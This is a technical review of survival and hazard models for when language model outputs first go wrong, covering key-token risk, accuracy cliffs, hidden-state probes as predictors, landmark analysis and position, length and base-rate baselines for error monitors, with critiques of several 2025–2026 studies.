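In the results of Bogdanov and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 were most likely to take the reward early. Some of that pattern could come from mixing, because each model's runs included personas with very different hazards. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second rise in hazard late in the game, which mixing constant hazards cannot produce. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the early rise in the hazard of a right answer must likewise be real, but part of the later fall may occur because the easier problems have already finished.

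*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often an error in a model's written reasoning carried through to the answer, and found that the mix of tasks affected the comparison between early and late errors. Overall, the rate fell from 33.5% for early errors to 22.5% for late ones. Among errors with three or four steps left, however, it was 29.4% for early errors and 30.6% for late ones. The late errors in this group came mostly from short chains of reasoning, which were typical of a harder set of tasks where errors carried through more often.

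With one text per prompt and no measure of difficulty, researchers cannot tell whether the hazard really falls or only appears to fall because the texts differ in difficulty. With several continuations of each prompt, the hazard model can include a separate term for each prompt and estimate the effect of position by comparing continuations of the same prompt. This removes differences between prompts, but continuations of the same prompt can still differ in difficulty after they diverge.

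### Risk at a few key tokens

A constant hazard per token is also unrealistic because some tokens offer much more opportunity for error than others. In the box story, the text about the weather offers no chance to name the wrong object, and the risk is concentrated at the token after the letter C.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose a model with two error rates. If $k$ of $n$ tokens are key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, then

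$$P(\text{no error}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Suppose 90 of 1,000 tokens are key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are always right. The text then has a 40% chance of containing no error. If every token had a 1% chance of error, the chance of no error would be about 1 in 23,000.

If key tokens are always 9% of the text, though, survival still falls exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues reach a different conclusion by assuming that key tokens become rarer as a text gets longer. If their number grows with the square root of the length, survival falls more slowly than any exponential, and if the number stops growing, survival levels off. They cite evidence that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context, but this does not show that the share falls with length. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured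 the number of key tokens and both error rates together.

*Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) checked the reasoning steps in 24,000 responses to search problems from models of four sizes and found 5,318 first errors. Two types of step made up 57% of the opportunities for a first error but 92% of the errors. Per opportunity, a first error was therefore about nine times as likely at these steps as at the others. A hazard model should include the type of token or step. Otherwise, a change in how often each type occurs along the text will look like an effect of position.

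### The accuracy cliff

On repetitive tasks, accuracy falls faster than a constant hazard allows. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, asked models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to shift every letter in a string by one place, add long numbers, or multiply strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. They counted an answer as right only if every position was right. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed. They describe it with

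$$P(\text{all } N \text{ right}) = e^{-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}},$$

where $\alpha = 1$ gives a constant hazard. The fitted values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.003 to 1.10. For example, with $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.05$, accuracy is 92% at 25 items and practically zero at 100. A constant hazard that gave 92% at 25 items would give 72% at 100.

Hou and colleagues rejected a constant hazard for all 19 combinations of model and task. Three other formulas in which accuracy collapses at some length fitted about as well as this one, and the estimate of that length, between 7 and 344 items, hardly depended on which formula was used. They left out replies they could not parse, which were up to 9% of the total and mostly came from long problems. Counting these replies as wrong changed the estimated length by at most 5%.

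Differences in difficulty cannot explain the cliff in accuracy, because a mixture of constant hazards makes accuracy fall more slowly than an exponential. Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions are not independent. The data do not establish this, because independent errors would also produce a cliff if the error rate rose with the length of the problem. The error rate may be higher at every position of a long problem, or it may rise from the start of an answer to its end. Only the positions of the first errors could distinguish these explanations.

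### After a correct step and after a wrong one

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also argue that the error rate rises, in tasks where a model has to keep track of an exact state. In their main test, the model looks for a series of swaps that turns one ordering of numbers into another, and writes down the ordering after each swap. Their model sets the error rate at step $d$ to $\epsilon_0 + gd$, so the chance of completing $m$ steps without an error is at most

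$$\exp\Big(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{g\,m(m+1)}{2}\Big).$$

For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, they use $\epsilon_0 = 0.02$ and $g = 0.001$. They also measured the error rate over all steps that followed a correct step, which was 3.1%. A constant hazard of 3.1% has a half-life of 22 steps, which is also the depth at which GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 50%. The two curves differ at other depths:

| Steps needed | GPT-4o's accuracy | Constant hazard of 3.1% | Rising hazard |
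|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 73% | 77% |
| 30 | 34% | 39% | 34% |
| 41 to 50 (curves at 45) | 14% | 24% | 14% |

The rising hazard fits better, as expected, because Guo and colleagues chose its parameters to fit these data. A direct test also favored a rising hazard over a constant one. But Guo and colleagues, like Ord and like Hou and colleagues, compare problems of different lengths instead of positions within a text. Some long answers may also have reached the 8,192-token limit and counted as failures, which would exaggerate the decline at the greatest depths.

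After a wrong step, the error rate was 8.9%, nearly three times as high as after a correct one. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that errors cause more errors, but differences between texts could produce the same numbers. Suppose 78% of texts have an error rate of 1% at every step, the other 22% are more difficult and have a rate of 11.4%, and no error affects any other. The error rate is then 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one, because a wrong step is more likely to come from a difficult text. Sinha and colleagues themselves placed the errors in the history, which avoids this problem.

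The hazard of a first error includes only steps with no mistake before them. Neither rate is exactly this hazard, because each can include correct steps that follow an earlier mistake.

### Early peaks and late concentrations

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, report that first errors are most common at steps 3 to 5. They had 14 models solve 150 mathematics problems and used Gemini 3 Pro to judge each step. If each problem had a constant hazard, first errors would be most common at step 1, even if the hazard were higher for hard problems than for easy ones. The hazard therefore probably rises over the first few steps, perhaps because models often begin by restating the problem.

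The fall after step 5 is weaker evidence because the problems need only 2 to 10 essential steps, with a median of 5. Many solutions may have ended by then, and many others already contained an error. Zheng and colleagues use the pattern to justify a score that penalizes early errors more heavily. To know whether the risk itself falls, we would need the number of solutions still free of errors at each step.

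In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of AI agents and found that the original fault typically came 18% of the way through the run. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to estimate a hazard. Even a constant hazard could produce a median this early. For example, with a hazard of 20% per step and runs of 20 steps, the median first error among failed runs is at step 4, or 20% of the way through.

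Dividing by the length of the run adds another problem, because an error can make a run longer. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sent a question to the wrong colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A first error at step 10 is halfway through a run that stops at step 20, but only 10% of the way through a run that continues until step 100. *ARCHER* (2026) also divides the step of the first error by the length of the run, and calculates this measure only for runs with an error. A better agent that avoids most early errors could therefore score higher or lower, depending on which errors remain.

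Hallucinations in long summaries can show the opposite pattern and concentrate near the end. These counts usually include every error, not just the first, and one process can produce both patterns. Suppose a sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error if no earlier sentence has one, and a 15% chance otherwise. The hazard of a first error is then 5% at every sentence, but the share of texts with their first error at a given sentence falls from 5% at sentence 1 to 1.9% at sentence 20. The share with any error at that sentence rises from 5% to 11%.

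Hallucinations can therefore be concentrated late in a text even if the hazard is constant. They may also be concentrated there because later sentences contain more claims that can be wrong. Dividing the number of first errors by the number of claims in texts that are still error-free would address both problems.

### Tokens that change the outcome

Survival analysis can also describe events other than errors. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used it in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to measure how often a single sampled token would change a model's final answer. They first had GPT-3.5 answer a question by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they then tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each.

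This gives a distribution of final answers for each alternative. If it differs from the distribution for the original token by more than a set distance, the alternative is a forking token. The hazard at position $t$ is the total probability of the forking tokens there:

$$h(t) = \sum_{w\ \text{forking}} p(x_t = w \mid x_{<t}).$$

Bigelow and colleagues calculate this hazard from the model's own probabilities instead of counting events across many texts, so no text is censored. The paper prints survival as $1-\prod h(t)$, but the standard formula is $\prod(1-h(t))$. With a hazard of 10% at each of two positions, the standard formula gives 81% survival and the printed one gives 99%. The printed formula would also make survival rise along the text, but the paper's survival curves fall, so Bigelow and colleagues probably used the standard formula in their calculations.

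Survival at the end of the answer, averaged over 30 questions per task, ranged from 13% on a test of general knowledge to 33% on one of two mathematics tests, so the chance of sampling at least one forking token in an answer averaged 67% to 87%. In the paper's plotted examples, this risk mostly built up slowly over many tokens, with large hazards at only a few. The survival figures may be too low because Bigelow and colleagues weight each sampled continuation by its probability, even though likely continuations already appear more often in the sample. A few continuations can then dominate the distribution of answers and make two tokens look more different than they are.

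Survival is also hard to define once the model samples a harmless alternative, because the text has left the original path and the hazards calculated for that path may no longer apply.

A fork doesn't always lead to an error, since it can also replace a wrong answer with a right one. In one example, a question required GPT-3.5 to identify an actress. In continuations sampled before token 34, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the start of another actress's name, and after that nearly all continuations ended with the wrong answer. Writing "Robin" there would have led to very different answers. A lead-lag study would place the output onset at token 34.

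## Adding the internal signal to a hazard model

A hazard model can include a probe's reading as a predictor that changes from token to token. The coefficient on that reading measures whether a wrong internal state raises the risk of a first output error some tokens later.

### The model with and without the probe

As before, each text contributes one row per position up to its first output error. Let $w_{i,t}$ and $u_{i,t}$ be the output-error and internal-error scores of text $i$, as in the Granger regressions. For a reading $k$ tokens back, the hazard $h_i(t)$ follows

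$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,w_{i,t-j} + b_k\,u_{i,t-k}.$$

The position baselines $\alpha_t$ work as they do in Bogdanov and colleagues' model, in which the other predictors stayed constant throughout a run. The $a_j$ terms account for past output probabilities. If the probe's score was one unit higher $k$ tokens ago, the odds of a first error now are $e^{b_k}$ times as high. The smallest useful $k$ is 1, because $k=0$ compares two depths of the same column.

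A large $b_k$ means little until we compare the hazard model with the same model without the probe. Suppose the language model's output is uncertain at 10% of positions, where the hazard is 10%, and confident at the rest, where it is 1%. The probe reads "wrong" at 80% of the uncertain positions and 10% of the confident ones, and is otherwise unrelated to errors. The hazard is 5.2% after a reading of "wrong" and 1.2% after a reading of "right". A hazard model without output probabilities would give the probe a strong effect, although the probe adds nothing once we know whether the output was uncertain.

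As in a Granger test, the study should therefore report how much adding the probe improves predictions on held-out data. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison between models that predict how long people take to read each word. The first model contains word length, position, frequency and the previous reading time. The second adds surprisal, and the third adds a measure of how unexpectedly the hidden state moved. The paper also tests whether the plain distance between neighboring hidden states could predict reading times as well as that measure does. A lead-lag study needs a similar check, because a simple property of the hidden state may predict errors as well as the probe does.

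### The lead profile

Fitting the model separately for each $k$ and plotting $b_k$ against $k$ gives a lead profile. Its shape depends on the average delay between the internal error and the output error, and on how that delay varies.

Suppose the probe goes wrong once in each text and stays wrong, and the output error always follows exactly 20 tokens later. A reading from one token back is wrong at 20 positions per text, and only one of them has the output error, so the hazard after a wrong reading is 5%. The hazard rises to one in 11, or 9%, for a reading from 10 tokens back and to 100% for a reading from 20 tokens back, so the profile peaks at the true lead. At $k=21$ there are no wrong readings.

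Now suppose that once the probe has gone wrong, each later token has a 5% chance of an output error. The average lead is again 20 tokens, but the hazard after a wrong reading is 5% at every $k$, so the profile has no peak. A flat profile can therefore occur even when internal errors always come first. We would also expect one if the probe merely identified difficult texts, which have a higher risk throughout.

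The fits for different values of $k$ should all use the same rows. A reading from 35 tokens back exists only after token 35, so a comparison of $k=1$ with $k=35$ should exclude the first 35 positions from both fits.

The probe's score must also describe a single position, not an average over all positions so far. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) applies a probe to the running mean of a model's hidden states. Once a corrupted number enters the calculation, the score crosses its threshold and stays above it, because every later mean includes the corrupted positions. This helps detect the error but makes its timing less precise. If a score jumps from 0 to 1 after 10 tokens, its running mean reaches 0.3 at token 15, a delay of 5 tokens. If the score jumps after 100 tokens, the mean doesn't reach 0.3 until token 143, a delay of 43 tokens for the same internal error.

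### Predictions from a fixed landmark

The model above predicts the risk at a single position. Predicting the chance of an error over the next 20 tokens also requires accounting for how the probe's reading might change. Suppose the hazard is 1% while the probe's reading is correct and 10% once it is wrong, and a correct reading has a 5% chance of becoming permanently wrong after each token. If the reading is correct now, the chance of 20 tokens without an error is 50%. Holding the reading fixed and multiplying the 20 probabilities of no error would give 82%.

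Landmark analysis avoids having to model the probe's future. The researcher chooses a position $s$, keeps only the texts still free of output errors there, and predicts later errors from the history $\mathcal{H}_s$ up to that position:

$$P(T \le s+\Delta \mid T > s,\ \mathcal{H}_s),$$

where $T$ is the position of the first error and $\Delta$ is the length of the window. The analysis then repeats at later landmarks, such as tokens 50, 100 and 150. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) describes this as fitting an ordinary survival model at several points in time. It also states the assumption that, given the history so far, the end of observation carries no further information about when the event would occur. Texts that end inside the window are a problem if the model tends to stop early when it is about to fail.

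The set of texts differs between landmarks. By token 150, many of the harder texts have had an error and dropped out, so a higher AUROC there than at token 50 does not show that the probe's signal became clearer. For a fair comparison, we can evaluate every landmark on the same texts, those still error-free at the latest landmark, though these are unusually easy.

### Readings that stop at the error

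Some predictors, such as the words of a supplied text, have a value whether or not the model has made an error. But after the first output error in a free-running text, the model's input includes that error, so a probe's later readings no longer describe an error-free text. If the run stops at the error, there are no later readings.

This affects any average of the readings. Suppose the probe always scores 0 on the easy prompts in the earlier mixture and 1 on the hard ones. The average score among the surviving texts then falls from 0.5 to 0.07 in 50 tokens, although no text's score has changed. If a researcher fits a typical curve to the available readings and uses it to predict errors, the later part of the curve will be too low.

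A joint model estimates the signal and the hazard together:

$$u_{i,t} = m_i(t) + e_{i,t}, \qquad \log\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j\,w_{i,t-j} + b\,m_i(t-k).$$

Here $m_i(t)$ is the underlying internal error and $e_{i,t}$ is the probe's noise. The fit uses both the readings and the position where they stop, so an early error in a text is also evidence about that text's $m_i$. Separating out the noise matters because a model that uses the raw reading will recover only about half of a small effect if the noise has the same variance as the underlying signal.

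Giving the output score its own noise term would also address the problem in Granger tests where the cleaner measurement seems to come first. But the result depends on the assumed shape of $m_i(t)$. A straight line suits a record that weakens slowly but fits badly if the record of box C flips at a single token. Joint models also usually use later readings to estimate $m_i(t)$, so they can make an onset appear earlier than it was, as a Kalman smoother does.

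### Totals that grow with survival

The most serious mistake is to summarize a signal over the whole observed text and then use the summary to predict how long the text lasted. If the topic of every conversation shifts by 0.5 units at each turn after the first, with no effect on errors, a conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total shift of 0.5, and one that lasts until turn 8 has a total of 3.5. A regression of survival time on the total would make topic shifts appear to protect against failure, when the total is larger only because the conversation lasted longer.

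Other summaries have the same problem. If each turn has a 10% chance of an abrupt shift, 19% of two-turn conversations contain at least one, compared with 57% of eight-turn conversations, so abrupt shifts would seem protective too. Averages do not grow with conversation length, but they are noisier for short conversations, so extreme averages are more common in conversations that fail early.

The remedy is to use the running total at each turn and compare it only with other conversations' running totals at the same turn.

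### Does accumulated drift protect a model?

In *Time-to-Inconsistency* (2025), Li, Krishnan and Padman fitted survival models to 36,951 turns of conversation with nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly. The model then received up to eight follow-up messages meant to make it change its answer, such as a question about whether it was sure or a claim that most people disagreed. The researchers counted the first wrong answer as the event and treated conversations with no wrong answer through turn 8 as censored.

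The predictors did not include hidden states. A separate model turned each user message into a vector $e_t$, and the drift between consecutive messages was

$$D_t = 1-\cos(e_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad C_t = \sum_{s=2}^{t} D_s,$$

where $C_t$ is the cumulative drift. In a Cox model, which leaves the baseline risk at each turn free and lets each predictor multiply it, one more unit of $D_t$ multiplied the hazard by 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 and by 4.6 for GPT-4o. For cumulative drift, the hazard ratios were all below 1, at roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models which survive several shifts adapt to them.

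These coefficients are easy to misread because cumulative drift includes the latest shift. A unit of drift at the current turn therefore multiplies the hazard by the product of the two ratios. GPT-4o's ratio for the latest shift is 4.6, so if its ratio for cumulative drift were 0.5, the combined effect would be 2.3. A cumulative ratio below 1 describes the effect of earlier drift.

If the Cox model was fitted as described, that ratio probably isn't just the result of the total growing the longer a conversation survives. The model updates the total at every turn and compares conversations at the same turn, so the growth cancels out. But two other explanations for the ratio don't require any adaptation.

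One possible explanation is selection, because the conversations most likely to fail drop out first. Suppose half of the conversations are firm and never fail, while the other half are weak and fail 60% of the time after a large shift and 20% of the time after a small one. After one large shift, 29% of the surviving conversations are weak, compared with 44% after one small shift. If the next shift is small in every conversation, the hazards are 5.7% and 8.9%. The hazard ratio for past drift is then 0.64, well inside the reported range, even though no conversation became safer.

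The other explanation comes from the benchmark, which Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Firm or Fickle?*. It has eight fixed types of follow-up message, and in the mixed-message experiment each conversation receives all eight once, in random order. High cumulative drift may therefore mean that the most unusual messages have already been used. If those messages are also the most persuasive, such as the ones that propose a specific wrong answer, the remaining turns are easier for the model. *Time-to-Inconsistency* lists message length but not message type among its predictors, so the effect of drift could largely be the effect of particular messages.

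The survival-dependent total is also a concern for the study's other main method, accelerated failure time models. These predict the logarithm of the failure time from one set of summaries per conversation, including aggregated drift. The main text and appendices don't specify whether those summaries stop at the first wrong answer. If they do, they partly encode the survival time the model has to predict. If they cover all eight turns, they include messages sent after the failure. In either case, a live monitor could not calculate them in advance.

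The accuracy figures are odd enough that this is worth checking. The Brier score is the average squared error of a predicted probability, so predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. The accelerated failure time models averaged about 0.18 over the eight turns, but the Cox models averaged 0.34, which is worse than always predicting 50%. At turn 8, the log-normal accelerated failure time model scored 0.000, which would require near-certain, correct predictions for every conversation scored. The summaries may have revealed the outcome, or the scoring may have left out the censored conversations, in which case a model could get that score by predicting failure for every conversation.

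Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute the gap to the Cox model's assumption that each predictor's effect stays proportional over time, which their tests reject for message-to-message drift. That can't be the full explanation. The best-calibrated model used a Weibull distribution, whose hazard is

$$h(t) = k\,t^{k-1}e^{-k\mu},$$

where $\mu$ contains the predictors. They multiply the hazard by the same factor at every $t$, so this model makes the same assumption.

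The study's comparison of risk groups seems to contradict its claim that cumulative drift protects against failure. It describes the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and reports a median survival of 4.2 turns for that group, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. However, the high-risk group's median ranges from 4.1 to 4.6 turns across the six survival models, and groups based only on drift would be identical for all six. The groups were more likely based on each model's predicted risk, in which case the comparison shows that the predictions were useful, but not whether drift raises or lowers risk. If the groups did use drift, the totals must have included drift after failure, since otherwise the conversations that failed early would have had the smallest totals.

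The study also uses an accelerated failure time model as a monitor and reports that it flags most failing conversations several turns ahead, with a modest number of false alerts. This lead needs to be compared with a baseline, because a rule that always raises an alert at turn 1 would have a three-turn lead on any failure at turn 4. The monitor's inputs also include the language model's identity and the question's subject and difficulty, which are all known before the first follow-up. Only a comparison with a monitor that lacks the drift measures could show whether changes during the conversation contributed to the warnings.

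### Early signals in running agents

Two studies of AI agents come closer to landmark analysis, but their results support different conclusions. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They collected 800 episodes for each model in each environment. For each of the first six rounds, they trained a linear probe on the episodes still running. The probe predicted eventual failure from the hidden state at the end of the agent's latest action. They tested each probe on tasks that were not in its training data.

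On TextCraft, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B after one round. On WebShop, the AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.59 at round 1 to 0.90 at round 3. The probe for Llama-3.2-3B became informative there only after round 2.

Ruan and colleagues also compared monitors with and without the probe. Their baseline used the average log-probability of the agent's words, the length of the text and the number of error messages so far. They set each monitor's thresholds to let about 95% of successful episodes finish, then measured how many tokens it saved by stopping episodes early. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the baseline saved 9.9% of tokens and the probe saved 41.6%. Adding the baseline's features to the probe did not improve the result, so the hidden states seem to already contain the information in those features.

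The baseline is weak, though, because it reduces the output probabilities to averages and does not use the text. The probe uses the hidden state from after the agent has written its action. If that action already contains the decisive mistake, the probe is detecting an error rather than predicting one. The labels record only whether the whole episode failed, so the results can't distinguish detection from prediction.

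In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), early signals were much weaker. Five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, answered difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web. At each step the models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated perplexity, entropy and similar measures from the token probabilities. Stated confidence at the final step separated successful from failed runs with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through the run, no measure exceeded 0.60, and at 90% of the run all were below 0.70. Classifiers that combined five measures did no better than confidence alone.

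Nobody can know how far along a run is until it ends, so these percentages are not landmarks. The main prompt was also about how likely the current step was to find relevant information, not whether the final answer would be right. Two alternative prompts about the final answer gave the same pattern on one model and two sets of questions, so the wording is probably not the main reason for it.

Li, Yu and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of approach. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained a step where the agent explicitly abandoned its current approach. Confidence was nearly unrelated to success before the last such change and became more informative over the next five steps, including among questions of similar difficulty. But steps after the last change also tend to be close to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway. Comparing runs with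 and without a change at the same step would help separate these two explanations.

Early output signals are sometimes informative. On command-line tasks, where actions have lasting effects, stated confidence halfway through the run had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. When GLM-4.7 ran web searches, its own confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 at the halfway point, while a second language model that read only the run so far reached 0.68. The text therefore already contained some information that the confidence scores lacked.

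These results don't yet show that hidden states give an early warning and outputs do not, because the studies also differ in training and run length. Ruan and colleagues trained their probes on labeled episodes, while most of the scores in *Last Step Matters* had no training. The tests on repetition loops had the same imbalance. More than a third of the episodes in the probe study ended within two rounds, so round 1 was often at least half of the episode, whereas the web searches averaged 14 to 32 steps, depending on the question set.

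## Base rates, position and length as rival explanations

A probe can rank positions well and still raise mostly false alarms, because errors start at few positions. Its accuracy may also come from detecting something simpler than an internal error, such as the number of tokens so far, the length of the answer or the difficulty of the question.

### Precision when onsets are rare

Let $\pi$ be the share of tokens that fall in a warning window, such as the 20 tokens before an output error. Suppose a probe flags a share $s$ of the tokens in these windows (its sensitivity) and a share $f$ of all other tokens. By Bayes' rule, its precision, the share of flagged tokens that really are in a warning window, is

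$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

If every text has 500 tokens and one output error, a 20-token warning window covers 4% of the tokens. Out of 10,000 tokens, a probe with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5% correctly flags 320 of the 400 tokens in the windows and wrongly flags 480 of the other 9,600, so its precision is 40%. If only one text in ten contains an error, the windows cover 0.4% of the tokens. The same probe then flags 32 tokens correctly and 498 wrongly, so its precision is 6%. It would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% to bring its precision back to 40%.

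The probe's AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how many tokens of each kind there are. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.96 whether its precision is 40% or 6%. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision across all levels of sensitivity, does depend on the base rate. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

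AUROC also includes performance at false-positive rates too high to accept in practice. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares how well a probe and a predictor based on output entropy find physics questions where a model is sensitive to misleading shortcuts. The probe had the higher AUROC, 0.760 against 0.727, though with only 135 groups of questions the difference could easily be due to chance. At a false-positive rate of 10%, however, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive groups and the entropy predictor missed 64%.

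### Many chances for an alarm in one run

False alarms accumulate within a run, which lowers precision further. In Gao's example, a false-alarm rate of 5% per reading becomes 40% over a run with 10 independent readings. Suppose one run in ten fails and a monitor with that 40% rate catches 80% of the failures. Out of 1,000 runs, it flags 80 failed runs and 361 successful ones, so 18% of its alarms are correct. A monitor that catches the same share of failures but has a false-alarm rate of 5% per run would flag 45 successful runs, and 64% of its alarms would be correct.

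Certifying a false-alarm rate of at most 10% per run at 95% confidence requires at least 29 independent error-free cases. In Gao's test of an agent that uses a web browser, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but only 23 such cases were available. If the true false-alarm rate at some threshold were 10%, there would be a 9% chance that all 23 stayed below the threshold, which is more than the 5% allowed. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, so its false-alarm rate of zero is no evidence that it works.

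With 100 error-free cases and a 5% limit, Gao's rule lets only one case exceed the threshold, rather than five. The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. In the test with malicious instructions, the probe's false alarm rate was nearly twice the intended 10%. Gao puts the chance of a gap that large at 0.17% if both sets of cases had come from the same distribution.

### Position alone

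Where errors become more common along a text, simply counting tokens can predict them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, tested this baseline on six models that describe images. The models wrote captions for 5,000 photographs, and the researchers used the photographs' object labels to find objects that the captions had invented. They then compared seven published detectors with the position of the object's first token in the caption. These are averages over the six models:

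| Signal | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.214 |
| Output entropy | 0.719 | 0.422 |
| Attention to the image | 0.813 | 0.504 |
| Attention to earlier words of the caption | 0.812 | 0.487 |
| Position in the caption | 0.797 | 0.455 |
| Position divided by caption length | 0.805 | 0.490 |

Position did nearly as well as the best internal signals without any information about the image or the words. (The last row needs the length of the finished caption, so a live monitor could not use it.)

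To test whether the detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object and recomputed its score. Deletion also removes information, so they also tried replacing the sentences with neutral text. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute 93% of the drop in the image-attention score and 98% of the drop in the caption-attention score to position. When they asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, invented objects appeared earlier and the performance of both attention scores fell to near chance.

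Some internal signals did add information beyond position. Adding the two attention scores to position barely raised AUPRC, from 0.51 to 0.53, but adding the other three internal detectors raised it to 0.66, and adding the two output measures raised it to 0.71. All of these scores come from the object's own token, so they do not measure whether a signal appears before the error. A lead-lag study still needs the position baseline, because a score that tracks position will rise before late errors regardless of what the model's record contains.

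### Length alone

Longer answers have more chances to contain an error. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses and 85% of the longest fifth.

Detectors that score whole answers can get much of their accuracy from length. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which tested models on chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence, the type of question and one other variable raised this only to 0.858. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. De Negri and colleagues' rule for repetition loops used only the length limit and had a nearly perfect AUROC.

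Comparing answers of similar length is one way to rule out length as an explanation. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided outputs into four groups by length. In every group, its internal detector had an AUROC of 0.955 to 0.980, higher than a separate judge model's. Length could still have helped the detector within the longest group, which ran from 174 to 854 characters, but it cannot explain most of the result. *The First Token Knows* (2026) instead used partial correlations to check a confidence score taken at the first token of the answer. On one set of questions, the score's correlation with answer length fell from about −0.14 to −0.03 once the analysis controlled for correctness. On another set, a correlation of up to −0.18 remained.

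For a live warning, the equivalent baseline is the number of tokens so far, which is position again.

### Text features and question difficulty

A classifier that reads the text can use features other than length, such as the topic or how often the model corrects itself. The probe in *Confidence Without Cause* beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.11 in AUROC and a classifier that used the model's written reasoning by 0.16. Adding hidden states to a combination of all the other predictors raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for this gain just included zero.

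A probe tested across many questions can also score well by detecting which questions are hard. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses three categories of questions, with accuracy ranging from 20% to 62%. A probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline at predicting which answers would be right, and that difference was within the variation between test folds.

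Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for when each answer reaches its conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly. Across questions, a probe on the hidden states predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, while a baseline using question features and output log-probabilities reached 0.681. Among 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe identified the right answer 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline. But in a larger set of pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one 78% of the time, and the paper finds that the probe's signal followed this timing. The probe may therefore have been detecting whether the model had finished.

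### Locating the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested probes against text, length and position together. They ran two versions of Qwen3, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. They divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens. For attempts that ended in a wrong answer, they sampled 8 or 16 new continuations from about every second step.

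The share of continuations from step $t$ that reach a right answer estimates the chance of success $V_t$. The failing step is the first step from which this chance never again exceeds 10%:

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}, \qquad t_{\text{fail}} = \min\{t : V_t^* \le 0.1\}.$$

Suppose five of eight continuations succeed from the start, none from step 2, three from step 4, and none from step 6 or any later step. The failing step is step 6, because the attempt was still recoverable at step 4.

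This definition gives three types of failure. In a capability gap, the attempt is unrecoverable from the start. In a near miss, it stays recoverable at every step tested but still ends wrong. In a PIT, it is recoverable at first and becomes unrecoverable partway through. Capability gaps made up 56% of the smaller model's failures and 53% of the larger model's. PITs made up 39% and 38%, and near misses 5% and 9%.

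Before evaluating the probes, the researchers decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC beat the best baseline without hidden states by at least 0.05. For predicting whether the final answer was right, that baseline was a classifier that used 11 features of the text, including how often the model checked or retraced its work and where the answer appeared. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.778 on the smaller model and 0.773 on the larger, while the probe reached 0.814 and 0.809. The probe was reliably better, but by less than the required 0.05. Adding its score to the text features also improved the prediction, so the hidden states provided some information that those features did not.

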